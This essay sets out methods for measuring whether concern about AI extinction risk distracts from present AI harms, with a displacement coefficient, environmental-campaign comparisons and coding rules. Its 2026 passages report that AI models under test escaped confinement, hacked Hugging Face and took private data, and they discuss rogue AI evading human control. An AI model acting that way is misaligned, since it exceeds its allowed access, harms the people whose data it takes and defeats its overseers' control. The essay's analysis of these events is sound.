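# How to measure whether one AI risk concern distracts from another

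## The claim that one AI concern distracts from another

People who worry about AI disagree about which of its dangers deserve the most effort, and since at least 2016 some have accused others of focusing on the wrong ones. The accusers usually say that talk of AI wiping out humanity takes public attention, press coverage, money and regulators' time away from harm that AI already causes. The usual reply is that the two concerns can coexist, or that each helps the other. A smaller number of people say that concern about existing harm distracts from the risk of extinction.

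Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. A standard wording, which critics quote in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, also covers outcomes that would "permanently or drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. A world in which people survived but never regained control would therefore count. Present harms are harms AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, lost jobs and surveillance.

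The labels "near term" and "long term" are imprecise. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas point out that "near term" is a poor name for bias and discrimination, which will persist for the foreseeable future, and that "long term" is a poor name for loss of control over AI, which may do serious damage within a decade. Job losses don't fit either label well, since some have already happened and many more are forecast.

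### Two groups, and the people in both

Bristow and colleagues describe two stereotyped camps, mainly to challenge the stereotypes. One, usually called AI ethics, grew out of critical theory, the social study of science, and research on algorithmic bias and fairness. Its members tend to see AI's harms as symptoms of existing prejudice and inequality, and much of the excitement about AI's abilities as hype. The Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, is a typical organisation in this camp. The other camp, AI safety or alignment, grew out of the problem of controlling a machine that pursues goals its makers specified badly. Many of its members come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited means. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is part of this camp.

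The safety and ethics camps disagree most deeply about how likely it is that someone will be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. People in the safety camp generally think this will happen eventually if the technology keeps developing. People in the ethics camp think it is negligibly likely, or impossible, for the foreseeable future. According to Bristow and colleagues, this disagreement contributes to many others, including the one about how far the two camps compete for a fixed pot of resources. If so, a person's opinion on whether existential risk is a distraction will partly reflect their opinion on whether the risk is real, so opinions about distraction are poor evidence of where attention or money went.

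Members of the ethics camp complain that the safety camp has been better organised and better at recruiting university students, getting sympathetic people into influential posts, and framing governments' responses. Some people in the safety camp dispute that any such imbalance exists.

Many people have both concerns. The two camps back many of the same policy proposals, and both doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge has tried to cover both kinds of risk since it opened in 2016, as its former academic director Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly note in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). This overlap makes it harder to count researchers, grants or newspaper articles for each side of the supposed contest, because any of them may belong to both.

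### The complaint before ChatGPT

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made an early and influential version of this claim in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, an essay published in *Nature* in October 2016. They had helped to organise a series of White House workshops on AI that year. They argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there were no agreed methods for assessing how such systems affect people over time.

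Crawford and Calo give good examples of the harms. ProPublica found that algorithms judges use to predict reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. A machine-learning system recommended sending home pneumonia patients who had asthma, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always moved such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records from which the system learned who needed further care. The essay gives much less evidence of distraction. Crawford and Calo observe that hypothetical scenarios, most often a machine that rules or destroys humanity, had dominated public debate about AI's social effects in the preceding few years, but they do not show that there would otherwise have been more research on deployed systems.

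In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from computing, the social sciences and the humanities for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The interviewees disagreed about how likely superintelligence (an AI that exceeds human intelligence) was, but agreed that the topic drew attention away from AI's opportunities and from critical and diverse voices. The study shows that this belief was widespread in the group before ChatGPT existed, but not that it was true. Chubb and colleagues state that they studied what experts thought about the stories in circulation, not the stories themselves.

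### The spring of 2023

The argument reached a wide public in 2023. OpenAI released its model GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures at first and eventually over 30,000. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google to warn about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

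Objections came quickly, some before the statement was out. In mid-May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton and the pause letter by urging people to focus on "problems of today" instead of science fiction dressed up as science. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied to the extinction statement itself in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and asked whether AI extinction was as pressing as an ongoing pandemic, the nuclear danger from the war in Ukraine, or climate change. They added that signatories who really thought current systems might kill everyone ought to be shutting down their data centres. This argument is about how to rank priorities, and whether it is right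 doesn't depend on whether the statement drew attention away from other causes.

Others claimed that talk of existential risk was already drawing attention or resources away from other problems. In June Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called existential risk a "ghost story" that people were using to "hijack attention" from the problem regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said that the science-fiction narrative distracts from tractable areas where work could start immediately. "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", an editorial in *Nature* the same month, said that such talk hinders effective regulation of present harms. In October Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention".

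Some industry executives made the same charge as the industry's critics. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to spend the public's time debating extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer challenges. Executives whose companies face regulation have their own reasons to emphasize some risks over others, whether they signed the extinction statement or dismissed it.

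The defenders gave two answers, which are easy to confuse. Price and Connelly replied to the *Nature* editorial in July that it is absurd to assume people cannot worry about two things at once. In other words, concern about existential risk need not take anything away from present harms. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME* in August, that work on AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction threats. Their argument is about what the work achieves, and it could be correct even if the two fields were competing hard for the same grants.

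### September 2026

The dispute resumed three years later, this time over warnings from inside the companies. Two events that summer had led up to it. OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their confined environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, and in late July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for a way to slow AI development.

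On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that two senior colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News) also reported Hubinger's estimate. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views, according to *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, Bloomberg).

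The executives followed on 12 September. In an essay on his website, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow how fast it improves its models so that safety work could keep up. He did not ask for a halt to training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed in posts the same day, which the news agency AFP quoted in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded. He said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (The Business Times). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it took nine hours for the four biggest laboratories to support a slower pace.

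Much of the press covered this as news about extinction, but Amodei also lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the risks. Economic disruption is close to what the ethics camp has been asking people to discuss.

Two columnists revived the claim on 14 September. One of them, Lennard (2026), wrote in The Intercept that existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", in a piece titled *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She found the timing suspicious because the executives were warning of extinction just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. If concern about present harms was already rising that September, a further rise afterwards would not by itself show that the warnings hadn't slowed it, and a fall might have had some other cause.

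Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thought Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but still made the charge of distraction. He cited the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who holds that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for real dangers whether or not anyone intends it. So the charge does not depend on bad faith, although many people who make it suspect bad faith.

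Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder version of the claim in an interview with Mills (2026), in *Wharton's Mollick*. He said that of course people should worry about the apocalypse, but that it was "stealing all the attention" from many other things. His examples include policy on jobs, as most critics' would, and, more unusually, the benefits of AI, such as better tutoring and health care.

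### Other losers, and the reverse charge

Some critics think that concern about extinction from AI also takes attention from causes that have nothing to do with AI. The fullest statement of this view is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema* magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers. They argue that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably draw attention from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises, as well as from AI's effects on workers, privacy and biased decisions.

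They also explain how this would happen, which few others did in 2023. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. Attention is also limited, and it tends to concentrate on a few subjects because people take cues from one another about what to attend to. Richards and colleagues separately worry that rules written with a rogue superintelligence in mind, such as limits on releasing models openly, might get in the way of rules meant to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Present harms could then be addressed less effectively even if legislators spent as much time on them as before.

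Limited attention does not by itself show that concern about AI extinction takes attention from present harms. An hour a legislator spends on AI extinction may come from pensions or farm policy. The two halves of the *Noema* claim are also in slight tension, because extinction talk cannot take the same attention from both climate change and algorithmic bias. Richards and colleagues concede that discussing rogue AI could help draw policymakers and the public to AI safety, which is close to the defenders' case.

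The reverse charge is that other AI agendas push out catastrophic risk. Bristow and colleagues report that people in the safety camp worry that dealing only with algorithmic harms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Price and Connelly made a similar charge in response to the *Nature* editorial. They objected that critics wanted to push existential risk aside in favour of immediate risks, and that a journal with *Nature*'s influence was helping them by dismissing the warnings as fearmongering. They argued that scientific bodies such as *Nature* had a duty to give the danger a hearing because no institution yet existed to assess it, and they asked the editors to reconsider. In the headline, the editors did ask people to stop talking about one risk because of another, but Price and Connelly offer no figures on whether anyone talked less about extinction as a result.

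Hardly anyone else in 2023 offered figures either. Whittaker, Buolamwini and the *Nature* editors asserted that attention or resources had moved or would move, while their opponents asserted that there was room for both concerns. Whether concern about existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between newspapers and foundations, or from year to year. Much of the data needed to check this was already public, in search statistics, foundations' lists of grants and the texts of bills, but no one began to put it together until towards the end of the year.

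## Stating the claim so that evidence can test it

Anyone who wants to use that data must first decide what the claim is. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in April 2024 that putting "all the focus" on existential threats takes the focus away from things that are important now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the remark as a typical example of the charge. Read literally, the remark can't be false, because if one subject gets all the focus, none is left for anything else. But existential risk has never had all the focus. People disagree about what happens to present harms when existential risk gets somewhat more of it, and the answer may depend on whose focus it is.

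### Five blanks to fill

"A distracts from B" becomes testable once it says which A, which B, which resource, whose resource, and over what period.

In their *Noema* essay, Richards and colleagues wrote that focusing on a rogue superintelligence "could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers" from work on more pressing risks, such as mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse of AI. A and B are fairly specific here. But the sentence covers three resources with three different owners (regulators' time, the public's attention and researchers' effort), it gives no period, and the word "could" makes it compatible with any result. Here is one version that could turn out to be wrong:

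> Between June 2023 and May 2025, US congressional committees held fewer hours of hearings on AI surveillance, disinformation and military misuse than they would have if hearing time on rogue superintelligence had stayed at its level of the previous two years.

Narrowing the claim to hearings loses some of what Richards and colleagues meant, because they were writing about regulators in general. They could fairly object that hearings are a poor measure of what regulators care about, though they then could not cite hearings in their favour either. If the claim about hearings turned out to be false, the claims about the public and about researchers would still be open. The claim about the public would need its own data, perhaps Google searches for deepfakes and facial recognition in the second half of 2023.

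The definition of A can change the result. Swoboda and colleagues point out that people on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" more or less interchangeably. They take existential risk to mean mainly human extinction, which people might cause by accident or misuse, for example by using AI to design a pathogen, or which might result from an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human survival. Richards and colleagues object only to talk of rogue AI. A newspaper article about AI-designed pathogens would therefore count towards A under the broader definition but not under the narrower one. Some articles about military misuse, which Richards and colleagues put under B, might also count towards A under the broader definition. A researcher who picks the definition after seeing the counts has a good chance of getting the answer they prefer.

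The answer can also depend on whose resources are measured and over what period. A foundation with a fixed AI budget may have to take money from concern B to fund concern A, even if American philanthropy as a whole does not. A statement about extinction might push other AI stories off front pages for a week but bring new reporters to the subject for years.

### The size of the effect

Displacement means that B receives less of a resource than it would have received if A had not risen, and complementarity means that it receives more. Both definitions compare what B receives with this counterfactual, which nobody can observe directly, rather than with what B received before A rose.

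The displacement coefficient, d, expresses the effect as a single number:

d = (B actual − B counterfactual) / (A actual − A counterfactual)

d is the change in B caused by A's rise, divided by the size of that rise, with both measured in the same units. If d is −1, each extra article about A leads to one fewer about B. If d is 0, A's rise has no effect on B, and if d is positive, B rises too.

Observed article counts alone can't show whether attention to existential risk reduced attention to present harms. Suppose that, in an invented group of newspapers, articles about existential risk rise from 20 to 90 a month and would have stayed at 20 without whatever caused the rise. Over the same period, articles about present harms rise from 80 to 110 a month. A defender of the existential-risk campaign could cite those 30 extra articles as proof that it did no damage. A critic could reply that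 AI had just become the biggest technology story in the world, and that articles about present harms would otherwise have reached 130. If the critic is right, d is (110 − 130) / 70, or about −0.29, so every ten extra articles about existential risk displaced about three about present harms. But if articles about present harms would have reached only 95, d is (110 − 95) / 70, or about +0.21, and the campaign increased coverage of present harms.

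| Present-harm articles a month if existential-risk coverage had not risen | Displacement coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| 80 | +0.43 |
| 95 | +0.21 |
| 110 | 0 |
| 130 | −0.29 |
| 180 | −1.00 |

A simple before-and-after comparison assumes, as in the top row, that coverage of present harms would have stayed at 80. That is a bad assumption for AI in 2023, because the release of GPT-4 probably increased interest in both kinds of risk. A common cause like this, which raises A and B together, can hide displacement.

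The table also shows that the observed counts are not useless. For full displacement, coverage of present harms would have had to be heading for 180 articles a month, more than double where it started. That seems a lot, so one could probably reject a coefficient of −1 here without a very good estimate of the counterfactual. Telling −0.1 from +0.1 is much harder, since an error of only ten articles in the counterfactual moves d by 0.14. (Ways of estimating the counterfactual are a subject of their own.)

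The coefficient is an average over the whole rise in A, so it can hide changes in the effect along the way. For example, the first 20 extra articles about existential risk might bring new reporters to AI, and the next 50 might compete for those reporters' time. The coefficient is also unreliable when A has hardly risen, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in the numerator greatly change the result. It measures only how much of the resource B lost or gained. Calling a loss a distraction also requires judging that the resource would have done more good with B.

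### Shares, labels and missed opportunities

In the newspaper example, the share of all articles on the two subjects that cover present harms falls from 80 to 55 per cent whether d is −0.29 or +0.21, so the falling share is not evidence of displacement.

A similar dispute arose in environmental campaigning, which has a longer record than AI. When American environmental groups took up climate change, critics accused them of neglecting older causes such as biodiversity. In *Paving the way or crowding out?*, Jessica Boscarino (2015) checked this using the groups' websites and accounts. Boscarino reports that the Environmental Defense Fund spent $6.1 million of an $18.7 million programme budget on climate in the late 1990s, and more than $47 million of $101 million in 2013. The share spent on everything else fell from about two thirds to a little over half, but the amount grew from $12.6 million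 to about $54 million. Without the climate work, that amount might have grown even faster, or it might have grown more slowly if climate change was what attracted new donors.

Boscarino expected to find displacement. She counted the issues that eight national groups listed on their websites between 1998 and 2013, before and after each group made climate change a priority. Five groups listed significantly more issues afterwards, and the other three showed no significant change. This is decent evidence against the charge that the groups had abandoned everything else. It is weaker evidence about displacement, because the study compares only before and after, and adding an issue to a web page takes almost no effort.

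Her most useful finding for anyone studying AI is that the groups began to describe their old work differently. In 2013 the Natural Resources Defense Council had seven priorities. One was global warming, and the Council's descriptions of five of the other six, including oceans and water supplies, also featured climate change prominently. A researcher sorting the Council's work by keyword might conclude that nearly all of it had become climate work. Its financial accounts could also mislead. Climate took at most 22 per cent of its programme spending before 2009 and at least 46 per cent from then on, but some of that increase is due to the Council's decision to start reporting climate and clean energy together in 2009.

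Something similar can happen in people's minds. *Ascendant Public Opinion* (Egan, Konisky and Mullin, 2022) describes how a new concern that people first see as part of a broader issue can come to dominate that issue. In American surveys, general concern for the environment is now more strongly associated with opinions about climate change than with opinions about any other environmental problem. This association doesn't show whether people care less about rivers than they otherwise would.

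Confusion is an obvious risk in AI because "AI safety" can refer to many kinds of work. Suppose a foundation renames its grants for auditing biased algorithms "AI safety" grants, and a researcher counts everything with that name as work on existential risk. Measured funding for existential risk (A) then rises by exactly as much as measured funding for work on bias (B) falls. The coefficient is −1, which looks like full displacement, even though no project's funding has changed.

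When a campaign describes its work in a new way, the work itself may also change. The British politician Zac Goldsmith, whom Boscarino quotes, recalled that once climate took over, people talked about forests as "sticks of carbon". A campaign that values forests for their carbon may save different forests than one that values them for their birds. The only way to tell whether the work changed is to look at what the campaign did.

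Opportunity cost is easier to confuse with displacement, because critics often have both in mind. Any dollar spent on A could have gone to B, but A displaces B only if the dollar would otherwise have gone to B. Between 2005 and 2009, the billionaire Julian Robertson gave the Environmental Defense Fund more than $40 million for work on climate change. This displaced the Fund's work on oceans only if he would otherwise have given the money to that work. If he would have kept it, the oceans programme lost nothing, even if it could have used the money well. Someone who thinks he should have chosen oceans is criticizing his priorities, perhaps rightly. Similarly, someone can criticize the priorities of a donor who gives to AI safety because of the risk of extinction and has never been interested in algorithmic bias, but that doesn't show that the donation displaced work on bias.

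### Does finite attention settle it?

The main reason people give for expecting displacement is that attention, time and money are finite. Political scientists and sociologists studied this idea for decades before anyone applied it to AI. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. It argues that the media and other arenas of public debate have finite "carrying capacities", so social problems and the people who promote them compete to get in and stay in. It also argues that a problem needs sustained drama to keep growing. If so, extinction risk has an advantage over less dramatic harms such as biased credit scores.

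In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu turned the idea into an explicit zero-sum theory, in which any new issue on the public agenda takes attention away from others. He pointed out that an evening newscast had room for 12 to 15 stories and the front page of the *New York Times* for about eight. He thought more television channels would not help much, because the tightest limit is how many issues the audience can attend to. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they like, people name no more than four or five on average.

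Zhu's model treats public concern as something issues win from one another. The change in concern about an issue equals what it gains minus what it loses:

change in concern = b × (coverage of this issue × concern about other issues) − c × (coverage of other issues × concern about this issue)

Here b and c are the strengths of the two effects. Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of news and polling from 1990 and 1991, using three issues: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. As he expected, news about the deficit and news about the conflict each drew concerned people away from the other issue, with about equal strength. Contrary to his expectation, news about either one increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters, who often speculated about damage to the economy when covering the deficit or the conflict.

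Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive and concluded that zero-sum competition is the general rule, with exceptions. That count favors the theory, because two of the four, the effects of recession news on concern about the deficit and about the war, were not statistically significant. That leaves two clear cases of competition and two in which coverage of one issue raised concern about another. Zhu also cited research on news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, which are closely related subjects, as the risks of AI are. It found that coverage of each disease was either independent of coverage of the others or reinforced it.

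A much longer test supports the general rule. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. They found that issues mostly compete, and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed over time. Some of this competition may come from the question, which leaves little room for two problems to rise together. Peng and Zhu also found that issues involving material values were more likely to compete, while issues involving postmaterialist values (roughly, quality of life and self-expression rather than economic and physical security) were more likely to cooperate. It is hard to say which group AI risks belong in, because lost jobs look material but privacy does not.

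Even if the total is strictly fixed, A's gain can come from subjects outside AI, and d depends on how much of it does. O stands for every subject other than A and B. B's loss and O's loss must add up to A's gain, so d is −1 only if O loses nothing. If O loses as much as A gains, d is 0. If O loses more than A gains, B also gains and d is positive.

Even when the total is fixed, estimating d requires knowing how large a pool A draws from and how much of it belonged to B, which is why "whose resource" is one of the blanks. Suppose, as an invented example, that a newspaper group publishes 5,000 articles a month, of which 130 would have been about present harms and 20 about existential risk. If existential risk gains 70 articles and every other subject shrinks in proportion to its size, present harms lose about two articles, and d is about −0.03. If the same starting counts and the same gain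 occur within a technology section with room for 200 articles, present harms lose about 51, and d is about −0.72.

Defenders of work on existential risk often go further and say that the two concerns are complements, not substitutes. In economics, people who take more of one substitute, such as tea, tend to want less of the other, such as coffee. With complements, such as printers and ink, having more of one tends to increase demand for the other. Defenders like to compare the two concerns to police incompetence and police corruption. Hardly anyone says that reporting on police incompetence distracts from police corruption. Editors don't limit themselves to one story a month about problems with the police, and if stories about botched investigations attract readers, an editor is probably more willing to run one about bribery. Coverage of both can grow at the expense of unrelated subjects,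 such as house prices.

Swoboda and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. They say existential risk is so broad that thinking about it leads people to consider many ways AI could go wrong.

The police comparison works because the same reporters and campaigners tend to care about both problems, and because a reform such as an independent inspector would help with both. In American drug policy, by contrast, people who want to send troops against the cartels and people who want more methadone clinics are mostly political opponents. When one group gains authority, the other group's proposals suffer, so it sounds natural to say that the war on the cartels distracts from treating addiction. AI is somewhere in between. Many people hold both concerns, but some of the best-known advocates on each side think the other side is badly wrong, and a critic who considers extinction extremely unlikely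 will not think that coverage of it helps their own cause.

The argument from finite attention is strongest where someone has a fixed amount of money, time or staff for AI and must divide it among risks. Examples are a foundation's AI programme, a single day of hearings on AI, and a newspaper with one AI reporter. Complementarity is more likely where the amount devoted to AI can grow at the expense of other subjects, and where interest in one risk carries over to another because the same people, laws or evidence bear on both. An institution can move from one situation to the other, for example when the newspaper hires a second AI reporter.

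### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues made the most careful attempt so far to set out the critics' reasoning and answer it. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. They drew on the *Nature* editorial of June 2023 and on other popular writing, and they say that they aimed at a plausible reconstruction, not at any one critic's exact position. Their version runs as follows:

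1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. (a) It increases hype and investment in AI. (b) It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation. (c) It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks. (d) It leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
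3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

The argument is valid, but it differs slightly from the one Richards and colleagues made. It has no premise that attention or money is finite. As written, it also needs all four effects, so refuting any one blocks the conclusion. A critic who cared only about (d) could drop the other three and argue from (d) alone.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. They add that more investment could pay for work on current problems as well as future ones. The point about ChatGPT is a good one, but it creates a problem for their later argument.

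One reply to the claim that talk of extinction gave AI executives more influence is that academics, politicians and others also signed the extinction statement, and that executives dominate policy debates in many industries. Tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down risks. This shows that executives have other sources of influence, but not that talk of extinction added nothing. The list of signatories also doesn't show whom legislators listened to.

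Swoboda and colleagues give thin evidence about how companies frame the debate. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. In July 2024 the press reported a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. The researchers infer from the first case that companies worry about immediate damage to their brands, and from the second that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But a company can apologize for a faulty product and still prefer to talk to legislators about the distant future. Swoboda and colleagues argue more convincingly that frightening people about extinction would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because it might well produce more of it.

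The premise about politicians is the closest to a claim about displacement. The evidence offered against it is that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk from the largest models, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. These examples refute the claim that politicians ignored present harms altogether. They are weak evidence about displacement, because a law that passed is part of what B actually received, and the question is whether B would otherwise have received more. Without the bill on catastrophic risk, California might have passed the same bills on deepfakes, or more of them, or stronger ones. The veto doesn't help much either, because if the resource is legislators' time, they had already spent it on the bill before Newsom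 vetoed it.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and they cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald as suggestive evidence that a focus on existential risk can increase attention to other risks. They cite it again when they reject the conclusion, because it found that search interest in AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown and that AI ethics organisations had continued to receive funding. But if the release of ChatGPT increased both investment in AI and worry about extinction, it presumably also increased interest in bias and deepfakes, which makes the finding about search interest hard to interpret. Steady interest after the release could even be a sign of displacement, if interest would otherwise have risen sharply.

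They also discuss Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasized existential risk. They think this was to be expected of an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison may not help them, because Goldsmith, the politician who complained about sticks of carbon, also complained that the intense focus on climate had led British politicians to back away from air pollution and biodiversity. Whether or not he was right, explaining why a summit favoured one subject does not show that the others did not suffer as a result.

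Swoboda and colleagues concede that talk of existential risk could cause "some" distraction, though not necessarily a significant amount. Their example is data governance, where someone worried about current AI might give high priority to removing bias and toxic language from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve little. Swoboda and colleagues never say how much distraction would be significant. Coefficients of −0.05 and −0.3 would both count as "some", but most of the critics they are answering would feel vindicated by −0.3.

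## Sorting and counting articles, grants and hearings

To count articles about existential risk and present harms, someone must first read each article and decide which it is about. The answer is often both or neither, because existential risk depends on how bad and how permanent an outcome would be, while present harm depends on whether it has already happened. A forecast that AI will put half of all office workers out of a job by 2035 is about neither, since unemployment on that scale would be terrible but survivable, and it hasn't happened yet.

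Coders (the people who assign the labels) should therefore answer two separate questions about each item instead of choosing between A and B:

- Does the writer or speaker discuss AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe? If so, the item counts towards existential risk (A).
- Does the writer or speaker discuss harm that an AI system has already caused? If so, the item counts towards present harms (B).

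Allowing only one label per item can make one concern appear to displace another when it hasn't. Suppose some newspapers publish 100 articles a month about present harms, and reporters start adding a paragraph about extinction to 20 of them. A coder who has to choose one label, and who finds extinction more striking, labels those 20 articles as existential risk. Measured coverage of present harms falls from 100 to 80 and measured coverage of existential risk rises by 20, so the displacement coefficient is −1, even though all 100 articles still report on present harms. If coders can use both labels, measured coverage of present harms stays at 100, measured coverage of existential risk still rises by 20, and the coefficient is 0.

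Giving an article both labels can also hide a loss of coverage. If a paragraph about extinction replaced one about a biased hiring tool, readers learned less about present harms, but the article's yes-or-no labels may not change. Labelling each paragraph instead of the whole article solves most of this problem. For hearings, coders can label each exchange and add up the minutes, whereas the Policy Agendas Project gives each congressional hearing a single topic. A $1 million grant counted in full under both labels would add $2 million to the total, so it is better to split the grant using the project's budget or report such grants separately.

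### Hard cases

The two questions give usable answers for most of the subjects that people argue about.

| Subject | Present harm (B) | Existential risk (A) | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | A drone that chose its own target has killed someone | Armed AI systems escape human command for good | An army plans to buy drone swarms |
| AI-aided cyberattacks | Criminals used a model to break into a hospital | An AI uses hacking to take permanent control | Banks may be the next target |
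| Biological misuse | Someone has used AI in an actual attack | A pathogen designed with AI could kill everyone | AI could help to cause a local outbreak |
| Mass job loss | A company has replaced staff with AI | People lose all economic power and can't regain it | Unemployment may reach 20 per cent |
| Concentration of power | A few firms use AI to dominate a market | AI makes a dictatorship permanent | One firm may win the race to build better AI |

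Biological misuse is hard to classify because some critics object only to talk of rogue AI. A researcher can label rogue AI and misuse separately and calculate the coefficient with and without misuse. If the result changes, the dispute is partly about what counts as existential risk.

Some researchers think present harms make an existential catastrophe more likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the term "risk factor" for something that is not an existential risk itself but raises the chance of one, as a war between great powers might. They suggest that AI surveillance, the power of technology companies and an AI arms race between states could be risk factors even if nobody builds human-level AI. They may be right, but a coder who applied their argument to every article would label nearly all coverage of surveillance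 as both A and B. The two counts would then rise and fall together, pushing the coefficient towards complementarity regardless of how newspapers divided their coverage. Coders should give an article about surveillance the A label only if its writer connects surveillance to a permanent catastrophe.

Articles that attack talk of extinction are also hard to classify. Lennard's column in The Intercept brings up extinction to dismiss it. If the resource is space in the press, the column should count towards A because it used some of that space on extinction. If the claim is about what readers worry about, the column probably shouldn't count. Adding a third label for whether the writer takes the risk seriously lets researchers count articles both ways.

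The hardest case to sort is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models under test obtained some private data, so the break-in caused actual harm. OpenAI also called it a "warning shot" because the agents had taken dangerous actions that no human directed, so it is also evidence about loss of control.

Press coverage varied in the same way. *Fortune* put Nolan's (2026) article, *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, in its cybersecurity section. She reported the break-in and quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, who said the models never strayed from the goal OpenAI had set them. She then described a worse case, in which nobody could find a model or shut it off. The newsletter Big Technology went further, calling the break-in a glimpse of how a smarter AI might come to eliminate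 people. Under the two questions, a plain report of the break-in counts only towards B, and the newsletter counts towards both. Nolan's article is a borderline case because a model that nobody can shut off is not necessarily a permanent catastrophe.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as in July, from a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Coders could give the A label only to articles that discuss rogue AI. This rule is easier to apply than one that asks whether the loss of control is permanent, but it is looser, because people might recapture a rogue AI.

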